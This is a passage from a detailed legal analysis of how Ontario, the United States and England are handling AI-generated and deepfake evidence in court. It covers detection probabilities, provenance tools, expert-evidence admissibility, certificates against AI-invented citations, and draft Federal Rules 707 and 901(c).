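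Nobody knows which column is closer to the truth for Ontario's civil courts, because undetected fakes can't be counted from court rulings. Fakes are probably more common among recordings that a party disputes than among all recordings. But dishonest people also dispute genuine recordings, so even with a good count of fakes, a judge would not know how suspicious to be of a particular exhibit.

She can start from the other evidence instead. For a tool that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of item, the calculation is

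odds of a fake after a flag = odds before the flag × (0.9 ÷ 0.1).

Suppose the judge concludes from the landlord's phone records and her public radio interview that the voicemail has a one in four chance of being a clone, which is odds of 1 to 3. A flag multiplies those odds by nine, to 9 to 3, raising the chance to 75%.

If the poor phone line reduces the tool's accuracy to 70% on both fakes and genuine recordings, the flag multiplies the odds of a clone by only 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3, and the chance of a clone rises to about 44%. On the balance of probabilities, the judge would then find the voicemail genuine, although the judge would have found it fake using the advertised accuracy.

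A second detector would help if it made different mistakes. If 20 of 1,000 recordings were fake, two independent tools, each 90% accurate on both fake and genuine recordings, would both flag about 16 fakes and 10 genuine recordings, so about 62% of their shared flags would be correct. But tools trained on similar examples tend to fail on the same files, so a second flag from such a tool adds much less evidence.

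Passing the test doesn't prove that a recording is authentic either. In the table's second column, the tool clears 660 recordings, 30 of which are fake. A clean result is even weaker evidence if the forger tried versions on the same software and submitted one that passed.

A flag is therefore a fair reason to ask the roofing company where its voicemail came from. On its own, it would rarely justify a finding that AI made the recording, and the 2026 draft requires that finding before the presumption applies.

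### Tracing where a file came from

A party can avoid some of these problems by showing how a recording was made. NIST, the American standards agency, defines provenance as the ability to trace the development of digital media. Proof of provenance doesn't depend on finding flaws in the sound or picture, so better generators do not necessarily weaken it.

The usual place to start is the original file, because it has been compressed fewer times than a forwarded copy and is more likely to have kept its metadata. Ordinary software can change a file's dates, though, so metadata is less secure than the description that eDiscovery Today's *A Practitioner’s Guide to Detecting Deep Fakes and Authenticating Digital Evidence* (2026) quotes, "the last line of defense against manufactured reality". Records outside the parties' control are better evidence. For example, a company manager would find it hard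 to alter a telephone carrier's log showing a call at 4:12 p.m., although the log could not show whether a person or a loudspeaker was talking.

An examiner could also search the manager's phone and computer. A voice-cloning program, a saved copy of the landlord's interview and several discarded versions of the message would be nearly decisive. Finding nothing would prove much less, because he might have used an online service or someone else's computer, and he has since replaced his phone. For photographs, an examiner can sometimes match tiny irregularities in an image to a particular camera's sensor, but heavy compression or processing can obscure them. S-RM (2026), a consultancy, says that forensic work typically produces an assessment with a stated level of confidence, not certainty. A full search is intrusive, since a phone may hold years of private messages and letters from lawyers.

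Content credentials are meant to record a file's history from the time the file is created. They follow a technical standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. When a camera that supports the standard takes a picture, it calculates a short digital fingerprint of the file, attaches a record of how the file was made, and signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. Editing software that supports the standard can add its own signed entry. If someone changes the picture without adding an entry, the fingerprint no longer matches. Anyone can check this with free software.

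A valid credential does not prove that a picture shows a real event. If a forger displays a fake on a good screen and photographs it, the camera will correctly record that it took a picture at that time. A stolen key or a fault in the camera could also put a valid signature on a false record. Most recordings have no credentials, and websites can remove them, so a court should not treat their absence as suspicious. Credentials would not help the roofing company, because an ordinary phone call has none.

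Watermarks, by contrast, mark what AI has made. Some generators hide a faint pattern in the pixels or sound that people don't notice but a matching detector can find. A watermark in the voicemail would be strong evidence against the company. But a forger can use software that doesn't add a watermark, and re-recording or heavy compression may damage an existing one. A watermark can also appear in honest evidence. If the company brightened a real photograph of the roof with an AI editor, the editor might mark the result even though the roof itself looks the same.

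Witnesses can give evidence about how a recording was made that the file itself doesn't contain. A colleague who sat beside the landlord while she made the call could say so under oath and be questioned about it. That is better evidence than her former assistant's opinion that the voice sounds like hers, because a good clone would sound like her even if she never made the call. The colleague could still be lying or remember the wrong day, and the judge would have to assess that in the same way as before voice cloning existed.

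## Expert evidence and the certificates already required

An audio examiner or accident engineer gives an opinion about events they did not see, unlike the colleague who sat beside the landlord during her call. Courts admit such opinions only under certain conditions, which they developed for human witnesses. In July 2025 the AI subcommittee proposed a version of these conditions for software.

### How Ontario admits expert opinion

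The main conditions come from *R. v. Mohan*, a 1994 case in which an Ontario pediatrician faced charges of sexually assaulting four patients. He wanted a psychiatrist to testify that he lacked the traits of someone likely to commit such offences. The Supreme Court of Canada refused to admit the evidence and set four criteria for expert opinion:

- It is relevant to an issue in the case.
- The judge or jury needs it, because the subject is outside ordinary knowledge.
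- No other rule of evidence excludes it.
- The witness is a properly qualified expert.

In *White Burgess* (2015), the court considered experts who may favour one side. Shareholders were suing a company's former auditors, and their expert was a partner in the accounting firm that had found the alleged errors, though she worked in a different office. The auditors argued that she could not be impartial, but the court admitted her evidence. It held that experts must be able and willing to give fair, objective and non-partisan evidence, and that an expert who swears to do so normally qualifies unless the opponent shows a realistic reason for concern. Milder doubts affect only the weight of the opinion.

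Even if an opinion meets these criteria, the judge must weigh the benefit of hearing it against the risks, such as spending too long on a side issue or having a jury defer too readily to the expert. If the opinion depends on novel or contested science, the judge must also find the science reliable for the expert's purpose.

Under rule 4.1.01 of the Rules of Civil Procedure, an expert hired by a party has a duty to be fair and to stay within his or her expertise, and this duty overrides any obligation to that party. Rule 53.03 requires a signed report, served before trial, that sets out the expert's qualifications, instructions, assumptions, research and reasons. The expert must also sign Form 53 to acknowledge the duty under rule 4.1.01.

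### The six requirements of July 2025

The July 2025 proposal covered AI output that would fall under those two rules "if testified to by a human witness". That limit matters in injury cases because the Court of Appeal for Ontario held in *Westerhof v. Gee Estate* (2015) that rule 53.03 does not apply to doctors who formed their opinions while treating the patient. An AI program that reads a scan during hospital treatment would probably not have to meet the proposed test, but the same program would if a lawyer commissioned the reading for trial.

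The Law Commission of Ontario supported the proposal and said that the first three requirements codify *Mohan* and the other three are additions for AI. These additions closely resemble the American federal rule on expert witnesses. The table applies all six requirements to the injured cyclist's case, in which an engineer now runs the speed program on the shop's security video and reports that the car was travelling at 62 km/h in a 50 km/h zone.

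| Requirement | Existing Canadian law | Question about the speed estimate |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Relevant and material | *Mohan* | Does the car's speed affect who was at fault? |
| (b) Necessary to assist the judge or jury | *Mohan* | Could they work out the speed by watching the video? |
| (c) No other rule excludes it | *Mohan* | Does it reveal privileged material, for example? |
| (d) Based on sufficiently valid and reliable facts or data | Usually a question of weight | Are the video's timing and the road measurements right? |
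| (e) Product of valid and reliable principles and methods | Required for novel or contested science | Can the program turn video into speed? |
| (f) Valid and reliable application to the facts | Usually a question of weight | Does it work on this camera, at night, in the rain? |

The estimate should meet the first three requirements easily, but it can fail the fourth even if the program is excellent. Suppose the program finds that the car covered 8.6 metres in 15 frames of video, and it assumes the camera recorded 30 frames a second. At that rate, 15 frames last half a second, so the program calculates a speed of 62 km/h. If the shop's recorder actually saved 25 frames a second, the 15 frames lasted 0.6 seconds, and the car was travelling at about 52 km/h. The engineer could check the frame rate by filming a stopwatch with the same camera.

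The fifth and sixth requirements distinguish between whether a method is good and whether it was used well. In the maker's tests, the program was within 8 km/h on nearly all the dry daylight clips but only 11 of the 20 rainy night ones. A judge could accept the method in general and still find that the engineer had used it in conditions where it wasn't reliable.

Under the proposal, the court "must find" that the output meets every requirement. The rainy-night estimate would therefore probably be excluded, although it has some value and a judge could otherwise admit it and give it little weight. An engineer who calculated the speed by hand from skid marks would not face the last three requirements as separate conditions of admission, unless the method was novel or contested. Treating software more strictly is defensible if nobody in the courtroom can explain how the program reached its answer,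 but less so if the engineer has confirmed the result with a test drive.

The Toronto Lawyers' Association argues that existing case law can cover AI evidence. That argument is stronger here than for deepfakes, because a judge can already treat a new AI program as novel science and demand proof of reliability. But judges may scrutinize a program less as it becomes familiar, even though its maker keeps changing it. The proposal would have required the same proof in every case.

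After the six requirements, the proposal gave the judge discretion to weigh probative value against prejudicial effect, much as existing law does. It omitted the fourth *Mohan* criterion, a properly qualified expert, perhaps because software has no qualifications or because the drafters assumed that a qualified person would present the output anyway.

### Whether a human expert must testify

The Ontario Bar Association agreed with the proposal only if courts would not admit an AI-generated report without an expert's testimony. It reasoned that a human expert understands the difference between truth and fabrication, understands the solemnity of the court process and the duty that comes with it, and can be held accountable for failing to answer impartially and truthfully.

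Accountability is the best of these reasons. A judge does not need to decide whether a program understands truth, because one that did could still be wrong about the car. A program cannot take an oath, explain under questioning why it ignored the rain, or be punished for lying. It also cannot sign Form 53 or take on the duty to the court that *White Burgess* requires, so the association's condition would mostly preserve existing law. The final rule should still state the condition expressly, because the July 2025 wording could describe a report that no human presents.

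But a human witness helps the court only if she can explain the result. The defence expert in *Puloka*, the Washington State case about an enhanced video, did not know how the tool had been trained. Lauwers has a related concern about lawyers. Wilbur reports that Lauwers cited a 2025 MIT study in which people who started with AI, instead of their own reasoning, often could not explain the answer minutes later. According to Wilbur, Lauwers has seen the same thing when judges press counsel. An engineer who accepts the program's figure and then writes reasons for it could have the same trouble under cross-examination.

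It may also be unclear who should testify, since the engineer knows about cars and roads while the program's developer knows about its training. The Law Commission suggested that the subcommittee write further rules on who qualifies as a witness for an AI system during discovery. LCJ, an American group that campaigns on litigation rules, raised a similar problem in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, asking whether a party can meaningfully test AI evidence at trial without a sponsoring expert to cross-examine.

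Requiring both witnesses in every case would prevent many litigants from using AI evidence. It would be more practical to require the testifying expert to have checked the result without relying on the program, or to explain why that was impossible. A test drive past the shop's camera would be enough, and the cyclist would not have to bring a developer to court.

The condition would also put a heavier burden on a party whose AI evidence was classed as opinion rather than fact. For factual AI evidence, the association was willing to accept a reusable certificate from an expert unless the other side challenged it. The cyclist's lawyer would therefore call the 62 km/h figure a measurement, like a reading from a radar gun, and the driver's lawyer would call it an opinion. The better test is whether getting the figure required expert judgment. If the engineer had to choose where the wheels were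 in a blurred frame, she should have to defend that choice in person.

### Whether the expert rule is still in the draft

According to Lindsay, the December 2025 draft still included the expert rule as Rule 3. Wilbur describes two pillars in the 2026 draft, acknowledged and unacknowledged AI evidence. He doesn't mention a separate rule for experts in that account or in his article on e-discovery.

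The subcommittee may have dropped the rule or merged it into the first pillar. Law Times gives accident investigators' tools as an example of acknowledged AI evidence, so the first pillar already seems to cover much of what experts would offer. The rule may also still be in the draft, and Lauwers or Wilbur may have left it out of a short summary. A merger seems most likely, but there is little evidence for it.

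*Summary of Proposed Changes to the Rules of Civil Procedure in Ontario* shows that the separate Civil Rules Review also proposed to codify when courts admit expert evidence, which they now decide under case law. The Review's working group later revised its proposals on experts, as Lerners' *Ontario Civil Rules Review* (2026) explains.It would be a reason to drop the code in the draft AI rules if two codes covered the same engineer's report, because parties could argue about which one applied.

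Without the rule, *Mohan* and *White Burgess* would still apply to the engineer, as would the requirement of a qualified witness. But under the first pillar a judge "may" ask for proof of validity and reliability, whereas under the rule the judge "must find" them. The cyclist's estimate would be more likely to be admitted, and the driver would have to persuade the judge to ask about the rain.

### The certificates already in force

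Since November 2023, the committee has amended the Rules of Civil Procedure three times to deal with invented citations and quotations. The amendments mainly concern the factum (a party's written argument) and the expert's report.

| Regulation | In force | Who must certify | What they certify |
|---|---|---|---|
| O. Reg. 383/23 | 1 January 2024 | The person who signs the certificate in an appeal factum | Every listed authority is authentic |
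| O. Reg. 384/24 | 1 December 2024 | Lawyers in all factums, and experts in their reports | Authorities are authentic, as are other documents and records in expert reports |
| O. Reg. 275/26 | 1 September 2026 | Lawyers, parties without lawyers, and experts | Quotations are accurate as well |

The Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 383/23* (2023) did not apply to expert reports. It presumed that an authority was authentic, unless there was evidence to the contrary, if it appeared on a court or government website, on the free case-law database CanLII, or with a commercial publisher of judgments. A lawyer who found each case on CanLII could therefore sign the certificate with little effort.

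The Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 384/24* (2024) extended the certificate to experts, with exceptions. An expert does not have to vouch for evidence she was given to analyse by the party that hired her, a source she mentions only because another expert cited it, or a document whose authenticity she doubts. But she must give details of any doubts about such material. The Ontario Bar Association's *Amendments to the Rules of Civil Procedure (O. Reg 384/24)* (2024) notes that the committee also added a certificate of authenticity to Form 53.

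That duty to report doubts could matter in the roofing case. If the company hires an audio examiner to check the voicemail, she does not have to certify that it is real, but if she hears signs of cloning, she must describe them in her report. The company could then decide not to call her as a witness, and the landlord might never see the report.

The 2026 amendment requires experts to certify that every quotation from an authority, document or record is accurate. None of the three regulations requires testing of the expert's software. The engineer can truthfully certify every source and quotation in her report even if the program she relied on miscalculated the speed.

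### The Superior Court's practice directions

Practice directions are a court's instructions on how to conduct cases before it. *Using Generative AI in court a penny wise a pound foolish*, a law firm's article, dates the Ontario Superior Court of Justice's AI directions for civil and family cases to 13 November 2025. Burns (2025) reported them a week later in *Ontario Superior Court issues AI guidelines for civil, family cases*. The court announced the criminal version on 12 February 2026 in *New Practice Directions on the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Law Times' account of the June webinar dates all of them to February, but only the criminal one was new that month.

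The civil direction is now part of the Ontario Superior Court of Justice's *Consolidated Civil Provincial Practice Direction*, dated 17 March 2026. It makes lawyers and litigants responsible for the accuracy of their material even if someone else used the AI, and warns that the court "will not tolerate inadvertence". They must check AI-generated legal information against trusted sources and link cited cases to a public website where possible. Sanctions can include a public reprimand, costs, dismissal of the matter, contempt proceedings and, for lawyers, referral to their regulator, the Law Society of Ontario.

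The direction lists three kinds of AI error: cases that do not exist, fabricated quotations, and descriptions of real cases that misstate what the court decided. Ontario's certificates now cover the first two. A lawyer could still cite a real case, quote it accurately and misstate what the court decided without signing a false certificate.

Neither the certificates nor the civil direction applies in Small Claims Court, where many people have no lawyer. Manning, the litigator on the AI subcommittee, told Wilbur that a Small Claims Court judge had recently said AI-generated material was increasingly common and sometimes better written, but of doubtful accuracy.

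### What invented citations show about certification

The largest known costs order in Canada for AI-invented citations came from the Law Society Tribunal, which hears cases about lawyers' conduct. Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) reports the order, made in *Mazaheri v. Law Society of Ontario*. A suspended lawyer representing himself had used AI to write submissions and affidavits without checking them, and he cited both nonexistent cases and irrelevant real ones. The $31,150 was not purely a penalty for the citations, because the tribunal treated his use of AI as an additional aggravating factor. The previous record was $17,550, set by the Alberta Court of Appeal in 2026.

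*‘Out of character’* (Mach, 2026) reports that the tribunal suspended another Ontario lawyer for six months for lying about her use of ChatGPT, although she had no disciplinary history in a 30-year career.

The Rules of Civil Procedure do not govern the tribunal, so *Mazaheri* does not test the certificates. Law Times mentions a more revealing court case, in which Justice Fred Myers of the Superior Court referred a lawyer to the Law Society over a factum that cited real cases but contained fabricated quotations. Under the certificate then in force, a lawyer could truthfully certify every case in such a factum. Lauwers gave inaccurate quotations as the reason for the new certificate, which came into force that September. The committee has been adding certificates as new kinds of error appear.

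Courtready, a Canadian access-to-justice organization, counted 7 decisions about AI hallucinations in 2024, 87 in 2025 and 74 in the first half of 2026, according to InternetUA's *Канадського адвоката оштрафували на $31 000 через вигадані ШІ судові прецеденти* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Law Times' report. About 81% of the 168 decisions involved people representing themselves, and 32 involved lawyers.

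Those numbers rose sharply after Ontario extended its certificate to all factums in December 2024, but the rise doesn't show that certification failed. The numbers cover the whole country, and they also rose because more people were using AI and judges had learned to look for invented cases. Ontario might have had more invented cases without the certificate. A fairer test would compare lawyers' factums in Ontario with those in a province that has no certificate.

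The count shows that a certificate aimed at lawyers misses most of the problem. The 2024 regulation mentioned only a lawyer or someone the lawyer had authorized. The Ontario Bar Association understood it to cover litigants without lawyers too, but the committee did not say so expressly until the 2026 amendment. Even now, someone who doesn't know that a chatbot's citations need checking may sign the certificate in good faith.

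A certificate probably works best on a busy lawyer who would check if reminded. It does little to stop a dishonest lawyer, though it makes the lie easier to prove and punish. Myers is sceptical about deterrence and said at the June webinar that sanctions in the United States had not stopped lawyers from misusing AI. He would like the court's filing portal to detect hallucinations automatically.

Software can check citations automatically by comparing each one with a database of real judgments, but there is no such database for voicemails. If Ontario required the roofing company's manager to certify that no AI had made his recording, both an honest manager and one who had cloned the landlord's voice would sign. The court would still need the telephone records, the original file or an expert to determine whether the recording was genuine.

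## Rules proposed or adopted in the United States and England

In the United States, the federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has drafted a rule for each of the two problems that Ontario's draft addresses, but neither is in force. Proposed Rule 707 covers AI output that a party presents openly, and draft Rule 901(c) covers suspected deepfakes. The committee consists of judges, lawyers and officials, and proposes changes to the federal rules of evidence. England's Civil Justice Council, an advisory body, has instead studied the use of AI to write witness statements, expert reports and other court documents.

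### Rule 707 and AI output without an expert

American federal courts admit expert opinions under Rule 702. The party offering an opinion must show that it will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. An expert who relies on an AI program must meet these conditions for the program too, but a party might avoid them by offering the program's output without an expert. In its May report, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) gives the example of a facial-recognition match presented by someone who merely "pressed the button" and knows nothing about how the system works.

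Rule 707 would close that gap. The published version would have applied the Rule 702 conditions to "machine-generated" evidence if no expert presented it and the same conclusion would have counted as expert testimony had a person given it. *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, a guide by the law firm Proskauer, gives the example of an AI diagnostic report that concludes a doctor missed a diagnosis. Ontario's July 2025 proposal on expert evidence applied in almost the same circumstances. The American committee had voted on its version two months earlier, so Ontario's drafters may well have borrowed from it.

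The committee voted 8-1 on 2 May 2025 to publish the rule for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting. It had received 59 written comments by the deadline of 16 February 2026. Of these, 3 supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it.

Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad, since it could include faxes and emails. The committee had tried to limit the term by exempting "simple scientific instruments", and gave a mercury thermometer as one example. AAJ (2026), the American trial lawyers' association, pointed out that a mercury thermometer does not generate anything by machine. AAJ also saw a vast difference between a thermometer reading and a Google Maps result.

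Other critics feared that the rule would encourage parties to do without experts. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-enterprise law group, argued in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the text would probably bring more unreliable evidence into trials. The law professor Andrea Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Roth has the better argument on the law, because a rule that adds conditions cannot make evidence easier to admit. The critics may still be right about behaviour, since some lawyers who would have hired an expert could see the rule as permission not to.

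A few commenters wanted to wait because they saw no problem yet. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

The committee's revised draft covers only "artificial intelligence" and drops the exemption for instruments. It defines AI as a machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions". This wording resembles the OECD definition that the Law Commission of Ontario preferred, except that it leaves out "content". The party offering the evidence would have to give reasonable notice and would ordinarily need an expert to explain to the judge how the system produced a reliable result. In exceptional circumstances, other proof, such as convincing validation tests, could be enough.

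The expert might persuade the judge before trial and never appear in front of the jury. The jurors would then receive an AI conclusion without hearing anyone cross-examined about it. The committee suggests that judges consider warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

According to the committee's explanatory note, judges should also consider whether anyone tested the system in conditions like those of the case, which would expose the speed program's poor results on rainy nights. They should also ask whether the training data represent the population involved, which would help a landlord whose accent the voice-comparison program handles badly. The American draft therefore treats bias as part of reliability. Ontario judges could do the same if their own rule has no separate test for bias.

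The law professor Jeffrey Bellin instead proposes extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), he argues that American evidence law can already handle forgeries and AI tools used by experts, but that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. Courts generally would not let the officer repeat what another person had told him, because that is hearsay. The committee considers existing hearsay law a poor fit, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI system.

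Bellin's idea would suit a chatbot's opinion of an employee better than a speed estimate, because an engineer can check the measurements behind the estimate. Ontario's Civil Rules Committee would take a risk by adopting the idea, given what the court said about hearsay in *Circosta*, so the Legislature would be the safer body to make the change.

### Draft Rule 901(c) and the challenger's burden

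The deepfake rule began with a proposal by Grossman and Grimm, which is also the source of Ontario's July 2025 balancing test. The committee thought the proposal required too much of the challenger, who first had to prove that an item was probably fake.

The current draft lowers that burden and replaces the balancing test. The challenger must present evidence "sufficient to support a finding of fabrication", meaning evidence from which a reasonable person could conclude that generative AI made all or part of the item. The proponent must then show the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. This burden is heavier than the challenger's. It is also heavier than the usual American standard, which, much as in Ontario, requires only enough evidence to support a finding of authenticity.

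Ontario's July 2025 authenticity proposal has a similar title to Rule 901(c), but its first step is much easier to meet. If the roofing company's landlord said only that anyone could have cloned her voice, an Ontario judge who read "could reasonably be fabricated" broadly would make the company justify using the voicemail as evidence, but an American judge applying Rule 901(c) would not, because she had offered no evidence about this recording.

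The landlord's mobile records, which show no call to the company that day, would probably be enough under either test. The American judge would then ask whether the voicemail was probably real, a clearer question than Ontario's about value and prejudice. The company would need more than testimony from the former assistant who recognizes her voice. According to the committee's note, a witness with knowledge will not ordinarily be enough at this stage, because that witness may also have been fooled.

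Members of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules disagreed about how hard the first step would be. According to the minutes attached to the committee's report, Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department asked how anyone could produce evidence of fabrication if deepfakes are undetectable. Capra, the committee's adviser, suggested looking at which device a file came from, or whether it was found among genuine items. The chair, Judge Jesse Furman, worried that the step would be too easy, since a defendant might only need to swear that he was not the person in a video. Capra answered that the judge would still have to find the evidence sufficient, and that a simple claim would not be enough.

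This leaves it unclear whether a sworn denial is enough on its own. If it is, a landlord who left the voicemail can lie in an affidavit and force the company to prove the voicemail is real. If it isn't, a landlord who never called but has no phone records may be unable to challenge a convincing voice clone. Ontario could avoid this uncertainty by specifying in its final text how much weight a denial carries.

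The Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, asked trial judges about deepfake challenges. Among those who had never faced one, 82% would require some initial showing. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* reports that, in the judges' comments, 13% described a direct sign of fakery, such as a glitch, and 8% described indirect evidence, such as proof that the person had never been to the place shown.

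The draft's note also deals with lawyers who tell jurors that nothing can be trusted. It cites *United States v. Peterson* (2019), in which an appeal court upheld a decision to exclude a demonstration of how easily someone can fake a text message, because the defence had not connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments support that approach, since a general reminder about deepfakes made viewers less convinced by a genuine confession.

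### Why the American committee held back

Of the 931 judges who answered the survey, only 15 (1.6%) had encountered a deepfake challenge. That was the committee's main reason for waiting, but it is a poor measure of how many fakes courts receive, because it excludes fakes that nobody noticed and some of the 15 challenges may have concerned genuine recordings. Fewer than half of the judges surveyed replied, and Furman noted that deepfakes may appear first in state courts, for example in family cases. A narrow majority of the judges who had never faced a challenge still wanted the rules to address deepfakes.

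Some members thought existing law was adequate because forgeries have long been hard to detect, judges have experience with them, and knowingly presenting one is a crime. Shapiro warned that a special rule could encourage more challenges, delay trials and force the government to hire experts routinely. Furman replied that AI fakes differ from older forgeries because they are very easy to make, very hard to detect and unusually persuasive as sound or video. The federal public defender on the committee wanted to publish the draft for comment.

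Members also questioned why the rule should cover only generative AI. Capra said other fakes are much easier to detect, and that a broader rule would disturb settled law on matters such as social media evidence. But limiting the rule to generative AI would leave the same gap as Ontario's July 2025 wording, which did not cover forgeries made without AI.

On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to seek comment on either rule until it had heard from technical experts and lawyers. It chose to refine Rule 901(c) and keep it ready in case courts need it. PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* lists the next meeting for 15 October in Boston. The day after that meeting, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported warnings from OpenAI and Meta that courts could have difficulty detecting deepfakes. Those warnings strengthen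 the case for raising the standard of proof, but they also support Shapiro's doubt that a judge would spot fakes any better than a jury.

By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. The committee calculated that a deepfake rule published in summer 2026 could take effect no earlier than 1 December 2028. It did not publish one, so even if officials revive the project, the earliest date is now probably December 2029.

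Ontario can change its rules much faster than the United States can. American rule-makers who wait for a wave of deepfakes would have no rule for the first two or three years of it. Ontario's committee has changed its rules on citations three times since November 2023. This speed makes waiting less risky for Ontario, but it also makes adopting a rule now less risky, because the committee could correct a bad one sooner.

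### What American states have done

Louisiana's Act 250 of 2025, in force since that August, requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before they offer it in a civil case. This would matter if the roofing company's lawyer had ignored signs that the voicemail was cloned, but it would do little if the manager had hidden the forgery well, because a diligent lawyer could miss it.

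Expert groups in New York, California and Texas have studied deepfake evidence, and each suggested that courts should lead on policy for now, according to Esquire Solutions' *Federal Experts Weigh Rule Changes for Deepfake Evidence*. Bellin writes that the states have been unable to agree on a solution for AI evidence more generally.

Capra described to the federal committee two decisions that courts made without a specific rule. A New York appeal court excluded a video as an insufficiently authenticated deepfake, over a dissenting judge's objection that the majority was making parties prove in every case that their evidence was not fake. A federal court in Virginia faced a credible deepfake challenge to a video but held that a witness's testimony was enough to authenticate it. Capra said draft Rule 901(c) would change both results.

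### England's declarations about AI use

The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI in preparing court documents* describes the council's working group, led by Lord Justice Birss, which was asked to consider whether lawyers' use of AI to prepare court documents needs rules. According to the Law Gazette, the interim report covered statements of case (each side's formal account of its position), written arguments, witness statements and expert reports. Its proposals included an "enhanced statement of truth". English witnesses already sign a statement that they believe their evidence is true, and the enhanced version could add a declaration that AI had not helped to generate that evidence.

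The final report came out in autumn 2026. On 30 October, Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) reported the council's recommendation that the court be told about any use of AI in preparing witness statements and expert reports. This suggests a move from promising not to use AI to disclosing its use, which is more realistic now that ordinary writing software includes AI. *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (Carolino, 2026) notes that the recommendations also covered people who represent themselves.

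Suppose the roofing company's manager remembers only that the landlord "asked about" the second building, and a chatbot rewrites this as "instructed us to proceed". The manager may sign the statement without noticing the change, although it could decide the case. If he declared that he had used AI, the landlord's lawyer would have a reason to ask which words were his.

It is harder to decide how much AI use a witness should have to declare. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports that lawyers are unsure what counts as AI "influencing" a witness's evidence, and that even routine preparation and research might qualify. If a lawyer used AI to pick five emails from thousands and then asked a witness about those five, the software would have shaped the witness's statement without writing any of it. If witnesses had to declare such use, nearly all of them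 might have to make a declaration, and judges would learn little from it.

A UK judge has already instructed expert witnesses to be transparent about their use of AI. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reported on 9 November that the instruction matched one of the council's recommendations. An accident engineer who followed it would disclose that she had used the speed program. Ontario's certificates do not require this disclosure, since they cover only her sources and quotations.

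The council's project does not address deliberately false evidence, such as a voicemail cloned before the case began and offered as an exhibit, because its terms of reference concern the preparation of court documents. Neither a declaration nor an Ontario certificate would stop the forger. The declarations are not yet a general requirement. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* reports that the council wants a new practice direction, which English courts would have to issue.

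### Where Ontario would go further

The table compares the American and English proposals with Ontario's.

| Proposal | Material covered | Who must show what | Standard | Consequence | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Rule 707, as revised in May 2026 | AI output that resembles expert opinion, offered without an expert | Proponent: it is helpful and reliable | More likely than not | Exclusion if the proponent fails or gives no notice | Draft |
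| Grossman and Grimm's earlier deepfake rule | Evidence challenged as fake | Challenger: it is fake. Proponent: its value outweighs the prejudice | More likely than not for the challenger | Exclusion if the proponent fails | Not adopted |
| US Rule 901(c), May 2026 | Evidence challenged as made by generative AI | Challenger: some evidence of fabrication. Proponent: it is authentic | Enough to support a finding, then more likely than not | Exclusion if the proponent fails | Draft held in reserve |
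| English Civil Justice Council | Witness statements and expert reports prepared with AI | A declaration of AI use | No test of reliability | Depends on the practice direction | Recommendation |
| Ontario authenticity test, July 2025 | Challenged evidence that AI generated or modified | Court: it is believable and could be fabricated. Proponent: its value outweighs the prejudice | Balance of probabilities for the proponent | Exclusion if the proponent fails | Replaced by later drafts |
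| Ontario 2026 draft, disclosed AI | Evidence wholly or partly made with AI | Proponent, if the judge asks: details of the system and proof that it is valid and reliable | Not public | The judge may exclude it | Submitted to the Attorney General |
| Ontario 2026 draft, undisclosed AI | Material the court finds AI generated | Burden unclear | Not public | Presumed inadmissible | Submitted to the Attorney General |

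Ontario would go furthest in penalising failure to disclose AI use. Draft Rule 901(c) is about fabrication, so the roofing company's automatic call summary would raise no problem under it if the phone system really produced that summary. On Wilbur's account of Ontario's 2026 draft, the same summary would be presumptively inadmissible because the company had not disclosed the AI. The nearest American equivalent is the notice requirement in Rule 707, which applies only to output that resembles expert opinion. Ontario judges could also ask for prompts and training data in a wider range of cases, including when a witness uses AI to prove an ordinary fact.

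The American drafts are stricter about reliability. In every case Rule 707 covers, the proponent would have to prove that the output is reliable, usually through an expert. An Ontario judge "may" ask for proof but would not have to. The American rule would therefore better protect an injured cyclist without a lawyer if an insurer used the speed program against her without an expert. The federal rules also apply in criminal trials, unlike Ontario's civil rules.

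Ontario's position on AI-assisted affidavits is unclear. None of its certificates requires witnesses to disclose that a chatbot helped write their affidavits, so for now Ontario requires less of them than the English council recommends. But an affidavit drafted by a chatbot fits the literal meaning of "AI-generated material". If the presumption in the 2026 draft covers such affidavits, a witness who failed to mention the chatbot could lose the whole affidavit, even if it was entirely true.
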